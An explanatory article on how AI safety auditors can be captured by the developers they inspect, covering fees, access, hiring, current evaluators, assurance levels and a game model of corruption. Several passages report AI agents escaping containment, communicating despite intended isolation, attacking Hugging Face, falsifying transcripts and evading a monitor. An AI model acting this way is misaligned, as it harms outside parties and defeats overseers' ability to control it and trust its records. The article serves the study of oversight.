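# How to keep AI safety auditors honest over time: capture, corruption, rotation, retraining and re-certification

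## What is an AI safety auditor, and how can one be captured?

An AI safety auditor is a person or organisation outside an AI developer that checks the developer's safety claims and practices against a standard, using information the public does not have. The developers discussed here build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI systems at or near the best performance available. They keep much safety information confidential, including how they trained a model, which safeguards they run and how often those safeguards fail. An auditor sees some of this information and reports its conclusions to outsiders.

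That arrangement works only while the auditor stays honest, and the developer has many ways to discourage honesty. It usually picks the auditor and controls access to the models, often pays the fee, and may later hire the auditor's staff. Over several years, these pressures can make an auditor lenient even if nobody proposes a corrupt deal.

### What an audit examines

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit of a frontier developer as verifying the developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep access to non-public information.

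An AI safety auditor tests what a model can do, such as whether it can write working attack code, and tries to get past its safeguards. The auditor also checks whether security would stop a thief from copying the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained system. Audits cover internal use too, since developers run their own models to write code and conduct experiments, sometimes with wider permissions than any customer gets. Finally, the auditor reviews safety decisions, reading records and interviewing staff to find out who approved a release, on what evidence, and whether they followed the company's own rules.

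A good audit result in one area can mislead people about the rest of the company. An auditor might truthfully report that a company's public chatbot refuses to write malware, while the company runs a version without safeguards internally on badly monitored servers. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and it is their main reason for wanting auditors to examine the whole company.

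Audits also differ in how much the auditor verifies directly, and a developer has less to conceal from an auditor who verifies little. At the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, the auditor spends a few weeks testing one system, mostly through an API (the software interface that customers also use), and takes the company's statements largely at face value. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that this costs $300,000 to $600,000. At the second level, the auditor also repeats a sample of the developer's own tests and interviews staff across several departments, which takes months and costs perhaps $1 million or more. The top two levels are meant to catch deliberate deception. As of January 2026, a few reviews had reached the lowest level, and the technology and organisation needed for the top two did not exist.

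A developer's own safety team may run the same tests as an auditor, often with better access and far more computing power. But the team reports to managers who also want to ship the product, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. An outsider can raise a doubt that colleagues have stopped voicing. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found problems before release that developers then fixed.

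The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessments complement internal work and that developers may use them at the times and in the depth most likely to be informative. This is a fair description of voluntary practice, but it also means that the outside assessor works at the developer's discretion.

### One engagement, from selection to renewal

In an invented example, a developer called Marlow plans to release a model in the autumn and invites three audit firms to bid for the work. Marlow has read their past reports and knows which firm wrote the harshest one. It gives the contract to Tarn, a firm of thirty people. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* finds a conflict of interest at this point, before any testing begins.

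The two sides then negotiate scope, fee, duration, confidentiality and publication. Marlow can leave its internal models out of scope, or grant three weeks when Tarn asked for ten. Outsiders rarely see these terms. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers and evaluators almost always negotiate such contracts privately and case by case, and testing rarely lasts more than a few weeks and often lasts only days.

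Once work starts, Tarn needs accounts, generous query limits, a version of the model without safeguards, logs, and engineers who answer questions. Marlow can hold up the three-week job without refusing any of this, by taking nine days to reply instead of an hour. As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes, developers decide who gets access and in what form, and researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. As a partial remedy, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the auditor be allowed to conclude that the evidence was insufficient, so that withholding it no longer helps a developer pass.

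Tarn finds that Marlow's monitoring software misses about a tenth of what its internal AI agents do. It sends Marlow a draft so that Marlow can correct factual errors, which is fair and normal. Marlow's engineers dispute the severity, supply new logs and promise a patch by Friday. Tarn then changes "serious weakness" to "a gap the developer is addressing". The new wording may well be right, but a reader of the final report cannot tell whether Tarn changed it because of the new logs or because it wanted to stay on good terms with Marlow.

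Before publication, Marlow may ask for redactions. Some are legitimate, since publicly describing a weakness in a monitor helps anyone who wants to exploit it. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose a narrow right to request redactions, with the auditor keeping editorial control and stating whether any redaction affects the conclusions. They also discuss exit clauses, under which a developer could block publication of all the findings and disclose only that the engagement took place, its purpose and its dates.

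Four months later Marlow has another model to release. It can hire Tarn again, perhaps with earlier and better access, or hire someone else. It can also offer Tarn's lead tester a job at several times her salary, and it doesn't have to explain any of these choices to anyone.

### Capture and corruption

An auditor is corrupt if it knowingly fails to report a violation in return for a benefit. Tarn's lead tester acts corruptly if she knows about the monitoring gap but leaves it out of the report, expecting her firm to be rewarded with the next contract. An auditor is captured if it gradually comes to serve the interests of the party it inspects, with or without any illegal payment. Suppose that over four engagements Tarn's staff come to regard such gaps as normal, test less in areas where Marlow tends to object, and describe problems in the words Marlow's engineers would choose. Tarn has then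 been captured, even if its staff believe everything they report.

Penalties for concealment deter corrupt auditors but have little effect on captured ones. Corruption leaves a mismatch between what the auditor knew and what it reported, which an investigator with the working papers may be able to find. Capture changes what the auditor looks for, so the working papers and the report can agree perfectly.

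### Five channels of influence

Fees and contract renewals are the most familiar channel of capture. A contract can promise Tarn its fee whatever the audit finds, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because an auditor may still think that future work depends on a favourable report. They cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, as a warning. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron and was partly checking work it had helped design. Other professions have treated a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees as a threat to independence. A specialist AI audit firm would struggle to stay under such a limit because there are so few frontier developers.

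Developers can influence even an auditor that takes no money from them, because they control access to their models. A charity funded by donations still needs to see the next model, and *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) described safety testing as dependent on companies' voluntary cooperation. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators may therefore feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that would put their access at risk.

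The prospect of a future job affects individual testers more than the firms that employ them. Knowing that Marlow has well-paid posts can sway Tarn's testers even if Marlow makes no offer during the audit. Finance has long had this problem, and American law bars certain senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave the agency, from taking paid work with a bank they supervised. The incentive could also run the other way, since a tester who hopes for a security job might try to impress Marlow by finding more problems. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question.

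Auditors may know a developer's staff before the first contract. Kalkar and colleagues, drawing on work by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, report that many evaluators share professional and social circles with developers' staff and hold similar views about which AI risks matter. People who trained together and worry about the same things tend to overlook the same things. Working together for a long time also builds goodwill, which makes a harsh finding unpleasant to deliver.

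The last channel is dependence on the developer for information and expertise. The threat of losing access can make an auditor unwilling to report a violation, but an auditor who depends on the developer in this way may be willing to report one and never learn of it. Tarn hears about Marlow's internal systems from Marlow and needs Marlow's engineers to explain them. A commentary in Fortune (2026) observes that most frontier safety expertise sits inside the companies that build the models. Brundage and colleagues, citing aviation, warn that overseers without their own technical knowledge risk becoming rubber stamps for the companies they oversee. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator with an obvious interest in the matter, says that without deeper access, outsiders may soon find it hard to verify rigorous claims about loss of control over AI systems.

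### What the "bribe" stands for

Fees, access and jobs influence an auditor through its expectations about the future, while familiarity and dependence affect what it notices and believes. Marlow can benefit from all five without offering the auditor anything, even if its managers sincerely want a tough audit.

Game models of corruption represent capture as a single payment that a rule-breaker makes to an enforcer, meaning anyone who detects and reports violations, in exchange for silence. For an AI auditor, the payment stands for whatever the auditor would gain from a lenient report but lose by writing a strict one, such as a renewed contract, early access or a job. Its size is the value of that benefit multiplied by how much a lenient report raises the chance of getting it.

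Suppose renewal would bring Tarn $3 million in fees over three years, and Tarn puts the chance of renewal at 90 per cent after a mild report and 60 per cent after a severe one. A mild report is then worth (0.9 − 0.6) × $3 million, or $900,000, more in expected revenue than a severe one. Tarn's profit would rise by less, because doing the work costs money. Tarn has this incentive although nobody has offered it anything, so a prosecutor would find no payment to trace.

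Renewing an auditor's contract differs from paying an ordinary bribe in two ways. A bribe is an added expense, but if a law or its customers require Marlow to commission an audit, Marlow must pay some auditor anyway, so rewarding a lenient one costs it almost nothing extra. An ordinary bribe also follows the discovery of a particular violation, whereas the prospect of renewal can influence every report Tarn writes and what it chooses to test. A job offer, unlike a contract, benefits one tester rather than the whole firm, and that tester may be willing to hurt the firm's reputation to get the job.

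### Why time matters

Most of these pressures can grow with tenure, the length of time an auditor has worked for the same client. Tarn hires people for the Marlow account and builds tools that fit only Marlow's systems, so losing the client would hurt Tarn more each year. Its testers become more attractive recruits as they learn those systems, and they form friendships with Marlow's staff. An auditor that finds an old flaw in the fourth year also has to admit that it missed the flaw in the first three, which makes the flaw harder to report.

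But the auditor's knowledge also grows over time. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with continuous access learn a developer's systems, spend less time on orientation and can check whether earlier fixes still work. In a pilot at Anthropic, one tester from METR, a non-profit evaluator, found that changing a single setting caused the monitoring system to misclassify the activity of internal AI agents, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The tester needed only three weeks, so the case is better evidence for the value of inside knowledge than for that of long tenure. Still, an auditor who has to ask where the logs are in the first year may notice by the third that some are missing. The auditor can therefore come to depend less on the developer for information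 while the other channels of capture strengthen.

The chance that a violation reaches the report is the chance that the auditor finds it multiplied by the chance that the auditor then reports it. In an invented example, a new auditor finds 40 per cent of violations and reports 95 per cent of those, so 38 per cent of all violations reach the report. After four years, the same auditor might find 70 per cent and report 60 per cent of those, which raises the share to 42 per cent. After eight years, the auditor might find 75 per cent but report only 40 per cent of those, which lowers it to 30 per cent. With other figures, the share could peak in the first year or the twentieth, so deciding how long an auditor should stay requires evidence.

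Rotation means replacing the person or firm that audits a client after a set or random time. It is meant to weaken personal familiarity and, where the whole firm changes, the incentive to please the client to get the contract renewed. Retraining means giving working auditors further instruction in methods, standards or conduct, mainly to make them less dependent on the developer's expertise. Re-certification is a periodic test that auditors must pass to keep their licence or accreditation. It targets the same dependence by removing auditors whose skills have lapsed, though Kalkar and colleagues report that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet.

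The lure of future jobs with the client calls for a different tool, a cooling-off period during which a former auditor may not work there. Auditors' dependence on the developer for access is harder to deal with. Unless a law or contract guarantees access, even a newly appointed, well-trained and freshly certified auditor needs the developer's permission to see the model.

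## How independent are the bodies that inspect AI developers today?

Some of the bodies that inspect frontier developers take no money from them. But almost all need a developer's consent to see anything that isn't public, and developers often have a say in what the inspectors publish. METR has written candidly about being in this position.

### The main evaluators

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised non-profits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time employees in total working on frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had far fewer resources. Irregular, a commercial security company, tests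 what models can do in cyberattacks.

Taxpayers fund the two government institutes, so neither depends on developers' fees. Both have tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release. Some of these pilots included access to internal documents and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which is more than few private evaluators have seen. But developers take part voluntarily, and a government institute answers to politicians who may want to attract AI companies or protect a national champion. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence.

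Private evaluators are generally funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. Their contracts are usually confidential, so readers of a published result often can't tell what the developer paid or whether it could have blocked publication. Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside testers without naming them, so readers don't know whom to ask about these terms.

Evaluators have started to set rules for themselves. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, RAND, Transluce, SecureBio and AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum's first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and prohibits payment that depends on results. The forum recommends the standard as a baseline for contracts between evaluators and developers.

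### METR's rules on money, staff and publication

Donations pay for most of METR's work. Its donors include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute, which is also an evaluator. A technical assistance contract with the European AI Office supplies a small part of its income. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Without that ban, a developer's employees could give METR significant funding even if the company itself gave nothing.

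METR does accept free tokens, the units by which developers charge for the use of their models. It uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them would disrupt all of this work.

Inspection bodies are also connected to developers through hiring. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes explains that METR, which she heads, competes directly with frontier developers for the people it needs. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies. Good pay makes a developer's job offer less tempting, but it also means METR needs generous donors. METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in the relevant assessment.

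METR has no comparable protection for its access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early statement in which METR described informal pilots with Anthropic, OpenAI and others and said it did not yet have formal arrangements with access commitments. It has since carried out pilot risk assessments with five large developers. In return for access, it keeps secrets carefully, using six levels of confidentiality set out in *How we protect confidential information* (2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. This protects the developer but leaves few colleagues able to challenge the team's conclusions.

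METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the terms of its own publication. The report covers a pilot study of whether AI agents working inside AI companies could escape the companies' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response. It had also offered companies a "silent exit" from the pilot. METR removed some supporting detail from the published report without a specific note in the text.

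METR says that its need for strong working relationships with companies influenced the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions such as setting a fairly high bar for disputing a redaction. In some cases METR refrained from making an unflattering claim. There can be good editorial reasons for that, such as a claim being marginal or hard to support, but readers cannot check whether those reasons applied. METR had no fee at stake, so its account is good evidence that dependence on access can influence an evaluator even when the company isn't paying it.

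### What current assessments lack

Frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define it, does not yet exist as a full practice, but they count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach their lowest level.

Most evaluators see only what an ordinary customer sees. Those with early access rarely get it more than a few weeks before launch, and outsiders rarely if ever see training data or the inside of a model. The deepest private access that Brundage and colleagues knew of at the start of 2026 consisted of API testing, some internal documents, chains of thought, versions of a model without safeguards, written assurances from the company and one staff interview.

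Even simple tests can go wrong for reasons the evaluator can't see. A provider may switch to a weaker version of the model when its servers are busy, or update the model halfway through testing and invalidate the earlier results. Companies often decline to promise not to train on an evaluator's questions. If they do train on them, the next model may score well because the questions were in its training data.

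The gaps in coverage are even wider. Most assessments examine a single model at one point in time, although companies change their systems often. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture and no outside testing of Chinese systems before release.

Several authors have an interest in this diagnosis because they work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain from a larger market for audits. But their complaints about access are specific, and developers could refute them by publishing the access terms they offer.

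### The four assurance levels

The table sets out all four of the levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, which they call AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor can catch | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents or safeguards | Any intentional concealment; undisclosed systems |
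| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of model internals, detailed safety records, interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; practice that departs from policy | Problems in unsampled areas; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, staff and relevant internal communications | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion among several parties; tampered monitoring or hardware |
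| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods unknown even to well-funded experts |

The paper forecast that AAL-2 would become practical by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

Higher levels have stricter independence requirements. An AAL-1 auditor need only make the standard conflict-of-interest disclosures. At AAL-2, the auditor must also observe cooling-off periods, earn its revenue from several clients and disclose the terms of engagement. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit. Today's audits therefore combine the shallowest access with the loosest independence rules.

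METR doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels. It meets the main payment condition for AAL-3 by refusing fees, but its access has been closer to AAL-1. Many individual experts have the opposite problem. They know frontier systems well but own shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from holding equity directly in the audited developer but would allow other team members to do so if they disclosed it. They would also let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical work under someone else's lead. They make these concessions because so few people are qualified.

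### The developers' account

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large developers, divides outside assessment into three types by purpose. In "confirmation", outsiders repeat the developer's tests or review its methods and reasoning. In "robustness" work, they choose their own methods or attack the safeguards as a criminal might. In "supplementation", they provide expertise the developer lacks, for example by having a biologist design a test for its internal team.

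An outsider who supplements a developer's own work is useful, but is helping the developer rather than inspecting it. A firm that later reviews a test it designed is checking its own work, as Arthur Andersen partly did at Enron. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a strict boundary between assurance and consulting. The Forum also allows that a developer's own staff could do some open-ended assessments, if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that built and tested the safeguards, but Brundage and colleagues reject internal audit as a source of independent assurance.

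The two accounts differ most over access. The Forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and model weights. The security concern is real, because each additional person with access to a model's weights is another possible route for theft. Brundage and colleagues accept the concern but would address it with secure rooms, monitored devices and legal penalties, so that auditors could still see sensitive material.

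An assessor's independence depends heavily on who decides what information is necessary. A developer can estimate which documents a planned test requires, but neither the developer nor the assessor can know beforehand which log will contain evidence of an unexpected failure. The Forum itself notes that documents show how a system was meant to work but little about how it performs under stress. An assessor who sees only the documents listed at the outset could miss differences between intended and actual behavior.

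### FrontierMath and the undisclosed funder

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems. OpenAI had paid for its development. Epoch AI disclosed the funding on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath for its o3 model.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, except a set Epoch AI held back, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them.

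Epoch AI was building a test, not auditing a company, but auditors could sign the same kind of contract. The money alone would have mattered less if readers had known about it in November. The arrangement was serious because OpenAI, the funder, could see the answers and also decide when the public learned of its role. Nothing in Besiroglu's account implies that OpenAI trained on the problems or that Epoch AI altered a result. Epoch AI sensibly held back a set of problems, which allowed a check that didn't rely on OpenAI's promise.

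Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists donations of $70,000 or more. The largest recent donation is $22.7 million for general support from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, in October 2026. A grant of that size can let a research group do without developers' money, though the group may then have reason to worry about pleasing its donor.

### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

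The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. This was much more than the usual API access. OpenAI had planned only one visit, but it invited the investigators back for two days after they raised questions about how it had put together the data. After their second private report pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them again and supplied a broader set of transcripts. Reporting the gaps in writing may have helped them get better evidence.

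OpenAI chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's internal inquiry and planned repairs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and their remit did not include checking its claims. They could tell the public in detail how the agents behaved, but not whether OpenAI had handled the incident well or fixed its causes.

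By METR's own standard, this was a limited inquiry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs produced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. METR acknowledges that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

The evidence also included more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, too many for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The team also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale. An auditor has to establish that such records are genuine before relying on them.

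METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI. That amount falls within the range Brundage and colleagues give for the whole cost of an AAL-1 audit. METR could not spend the credits on salaries, and they probably cost OpenAI less than their list price. Still, few non-profits could have done the same analysis if OpenAI had charged for the API use.

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The private report contained more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's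 comments.

Wijk and colleagues also admit that knowing a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident affected their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. The report contains plenty that is embarrassing to OpenAI, which counts in favour of their independence, though somewhat less so because OpenAI had already discussed the incident in public and had less to gain from hiding it.

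A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for setting restrictive terms, not the investigators for accepting them. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes, and wanted the law to require this if companies won't offer it. An investigator with legal powers would not have to consider whether the next company would let it in.

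### Irregular's tests

In Irregular's 2026 cyber tests, models got out of the exercise and reached real companies. This raises a question about competence, because whoever runs such a test has to keep the model contained. An evaluator may be willing to report bad news and still run a test that harms outsiders. Developers can have the same problem, since the attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test that OpenAI was running itself.

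Such an accident can also create a conflict of interest, because the evaluator may want a mild account of what happened to protect its reputation for safe testing, and the developer may want one to protect its model. Neither should be the only party to investigate.

### Pressure and proven misconduct

None of these cases shows an AI auditor suppressing a finding for gain. Epoch AI admitted that it had kept a funder's role confidential, which misled people about a benchmark's origins but did not hide a violation. METR itself disclosed that concern for its relationships with companies had affected editorial decisions. This comes closer to the definition of capture, but nothing in METR's account shows that it knowingly concealed a violation. Irregular's tests are evidence of failed containment, not of dishonesty.

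The structural risk is well documented, and METR has confirmed that its dependence on developers affects its decisions. Even if the public record showed no worse cases, that would be weak evidence that none had occurred, because the contracts are confidential and some evaluators remain unnamed. To find out, someone would have to compare an evaluator's private report with the public one. After the Hugging Face investigation, only OpenAI and the investigators could do that.

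## Does exploration make enforcers honest or corrupt?

Exploration means switching strategy at random, regardless of payoff. It can leave most enforcers honest or most corrupt, depending on how often corrupt enforcers turn honest compared with how often honest ones turn corrupt. Lee, Sigmund and colleagues found this using a mathematical model of illegal logging in *Games of Corruption* (2015).

Nobody can yet observe how the honesty of AI auditors changes over decades, because the profession is only a few years old. A model can show which conditions push a population of enforcers towards honesty, though it can't replace such observations. In Lee and colleagues' model, one of these conditions is that clients can stop hiring enforcers. A law that makes audits compulsory removes this condition and changes the result.

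### The harvester-enforcer game

Two harvesters share a forest, and each can log legally or illegally. A harvester who logs legally earns less but keeps the forest healthy for both, which gives the other a benefit b at a net cost c to themselves. Both are better off if both comply than if both cheat, but each is better off cheating whatever the other does. So without enforcement, both cheat.

The two harvesters can hire an enforcer if both agree, and each then pays a fee s. An honest enforcer reports any harvester who cheats, and the community fines the cheater A. A corrupt enforcer accepts a bribe B, smaller than A, and reports nothing. Enforcers in the model notice every violation, and reporting one does not reduce their payoff.

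Lee and colleagues set b at 1, c at 0.5, A at 2, and both s and B at 0.2. Two harvesters who hire an enforcer and comply each earn 0.3, which is the benefit of 1 minus the cost of 0.5 and the fee of 0.2. A harvester who cheats a complying partner earns 0.6 if the enforcer is corrupt but loses 1.2 if the enforcer is honest. Two harvesters who cheat and hire no enforcer each earn zero.

Harvesters can combine these choices in five ways, but two of the combinations always do worse than an alternative and die out. Three strategies are left:

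- Compliers agree to hire an enforcer and log legally, provided the partner agrees to hire one too.
- Bribers agree to hire an enforcer but log illegally, hoping to get one who takes bribes.
- Refusers log illegally and won't hire anyone.

Lee and colleagues call these conditional cooperators, committing defectors and non-committing defectors.

When the model is applied to AI, the harvesters are developers and the enforcers are auditors. The fine stands for any harm an adverse report does to a developer, such as a delayed release. The bribe still stands for whatever the auditor gains by being lenient. The model covers corruption but not capture, because an enforcer who takes a bribe always knows about the violation.

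### How many honest enforcers are enough?

A harvester who has agreed to an enforcer can comply, at a cost of c, or cheat. Cheating costs A if the enforcer turns out to be honest and B if the enforcer is corrupt. If a fraction y of enforcers are honest and the harvester can't tell which, cheating costs yA + (1 − y)B on average. The two options cost the same when y equals

critical honest share = (c − B) / (A − B).

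With Lee and colleagues' values, this is (0.5 − 0.2) / (2 − 0.2), or about 0.17. Once more than one enforcer in six is honest, complying is cheaper than cheating. So few are enough because the fine is four times the cost of complying. Lee and colleagues assume a large fine throughout, but the formula also works for smaller ones. With a fine of 0.6, slightly above the 0.5 cost of complying, 75 per cent of enforcers would have to be honest.

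Two further changes, neither in the paper, make the model more like AI auditing. The first lets enforcers miss violations. If every enforcer notices only a fraction d of them, a cheat pays the fine or the bribe only that often, and the critical honest share becomes (c/d − B) / (A − B). At a detection rate of 40 per cent, the figure for a newly appointed auditor in the earlier invented example, the critical share rises from 17 to 58 per cent. At 25 per cent, cheating costs as much as complying even if every auditor is honest, so honesty alone does little to deter violations.

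The second change makes the bribe free for the developer. A renewed contract is nearly free when the developer needs an auditor anyway. If the developer pays nothing and the auditor still gains 0.2 from being lenient, the critical share is c/A, or 25 per cent.

### Two lasting outcomes without exploration

Lee and colleagues first assume that harvesters and enforcers change strategy only by social learning, copying those with higher payoffs. They model this with replicator dynamics, a standard set of equations in evolutionary game theory, in which each strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its current share times the difference between its payoff and the average payoff. For example, a strategy with a 20 per cent share and a payoff 0.1 above average gains 2 percentage points per unit of time. A strategy that nobody follows can't spread, because there is nobody to copy.

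Corrupt enforcers earn the same fees as honest ones, plus any bribes. Let x be the share of compliers among harvesters and z the share of bribers. A complier and a briber meet with probability 2xz, and a corrupt enforcer gets one bribe from such a pair. Two bribers meet with probability z² and pay two bribes. The corrupt enforcer's average extra income is therefore 2Bxz + 2Bz², or 2Bz(x + z), and the honest share y changes at the rate

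dy/dt = −2Bz(x + z) · y(1 − y).

This rate is never positive, so imitation cannot increase the share of honest enforcers. They need not die out, though, because the harvesters also copy one another and eventually stop paying bribes.

If the share of honest enforcers starts well above the critical level, compliers do better than bribers and replace them. Once the bribers are gone, honest and corrupt enforcers earn the same, so the honest share stops falling.

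If the honest share is below the critical level, bribers displace compliers. But two bribers under a corrupt enforcer each pay 0.4 in fees and bribes and gain nothing from each other. Refusers avoid that expense, so they replace the bribers. This leaves enforcers with no clients and no income. Honest and corrupt enforcers are again equally well off, so the honest share stays at the low level it has reached.

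Lee and colleagues ran the model from 100 random starting points. In 72 cases, all harvesters ended up complying, and in the other 28 they all ended up cheating without an enforcer. If enforcers did not copy one another, the proportion ending in compliance would be 1 minus the critical share, or about 83 per cent, so imitation among enforcers lowers the chance of a good outcome by roughly 11 percentage points. These figures depend on the chosen payoffs and the random starting points, so they are not estimates of how often real inspection systems succeed.

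Some enforcers remain corrupt even when every harvester complies, but they take no bribes because nobody offers any. An observer who saw no misconduct might conclude that all the enforcers were honest, and would learn otherwise only when harvesters had something to hide. Similarly, a clean record may not show that AI auditors are honest if they have so far inspected only developers with little to conceal.

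### What random switching adds

Lee and colleagues then let everyone occasionally switch strategy at random. Let e1 be the rate at which honest enforcers turn corrupt and e2 the rate at which corrupt ones turn honest. If both types earn the same, only these switches matter, and they balance when e1 · y = e2(1 − y). The honest share then settles at

y* = e2 / (e1 + e2).

In both lasting outcomes of the basic model, honest and corrupt enforcers earn the same income. With no difference in payoff to oppose it, even very rare switching moves the honest share towards y*. The population ends in compliance from any starting point if y* is above the critical honest share. If y* is below it, most harvesters end up cheating and refusing to hire anyone.

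With both rates at 0.002, the formula predicts an honest share of 0.5, but Lee and colleagues computed 0.45. The computed share is lower because harvesters explore too. By a rough calculation from the model's equations, about 0.2 per cent of them are trying out bribery at any moment, and their bribes give corrupt enforcers a slight advantage. Almost all harvesters comply, because 0.45 is far above 0.17.

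When e1 is six times e2, the formula predicts 0.14 and the computed value is 0.13, both below the critical share. In Lee and colleagues' calculation, 86 per cent of harvesters become refusers, 8 per cent bribers and 6 per cent compliers.

In the equal-rates case, even a thoroughly corrupt population recovers. Cheating spreads first, and harvesters then stop hiring enforcers because paying one gains them nothing. With no bribes to reward corruption, random switching slowly raises the share of honest enforcers. Once that share passes 17 per cent, a few harvesters who try hiring an enforcer and complying find it profitable, and others copy them until compliance becomes the norm.

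Whether exploration favours honesty or corruption therefore depends on the ratio of the two rates. Rearranging the two formulas shows that y* exceeds the critical share when e1/e2 is below (A − c) / (c − B), which is 5 for these payoffs. Honest enforcers could turn corrupt almost five times as often as corrupt ones reform, and the good outcome would still occur. If auditors find only 40 per cent of violations, however, corrupt auditors have to reform about 1.4 times as often as honest ones turn corrupt for that outcome to occur.

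Nobody has measured these rates for AI auditors, and assuming they are equal can affect a model's results. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, re-examined two classic models that treated every random switch as equally likely. When they used other plausible patterns of switching, both models produced less cooperation. The rates may also change over time, and *Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates* suggests external shocks as one possible cause. For example, a scandal in the audit profession might lead many auditors to reconsider their conduct in the same year.

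Lee and colleagues suggest that education, incentives from a higher authority and appeals to enforcers' long-term interests could make corrupt enforcers reform more often. They acknowledge that their model doesn't describe how any of these would work. Their result shows what would follow if education raised e2, but evidence that education does raise it has to come from elsewhere.

### What happens when clients know who is corrupt

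In another version of the model, harvesters always recognise an honest enforcer, and each harvester independently recognises a corrupt one with probability p. Compliers refuse to hire an enforcer they know to be corrupt, while bribers refuse one they believe to be honest. With p at 0.34 and no random switching, 95 of 100 random starts ended in cooperation, compared with 72 when harvesters had no such information.

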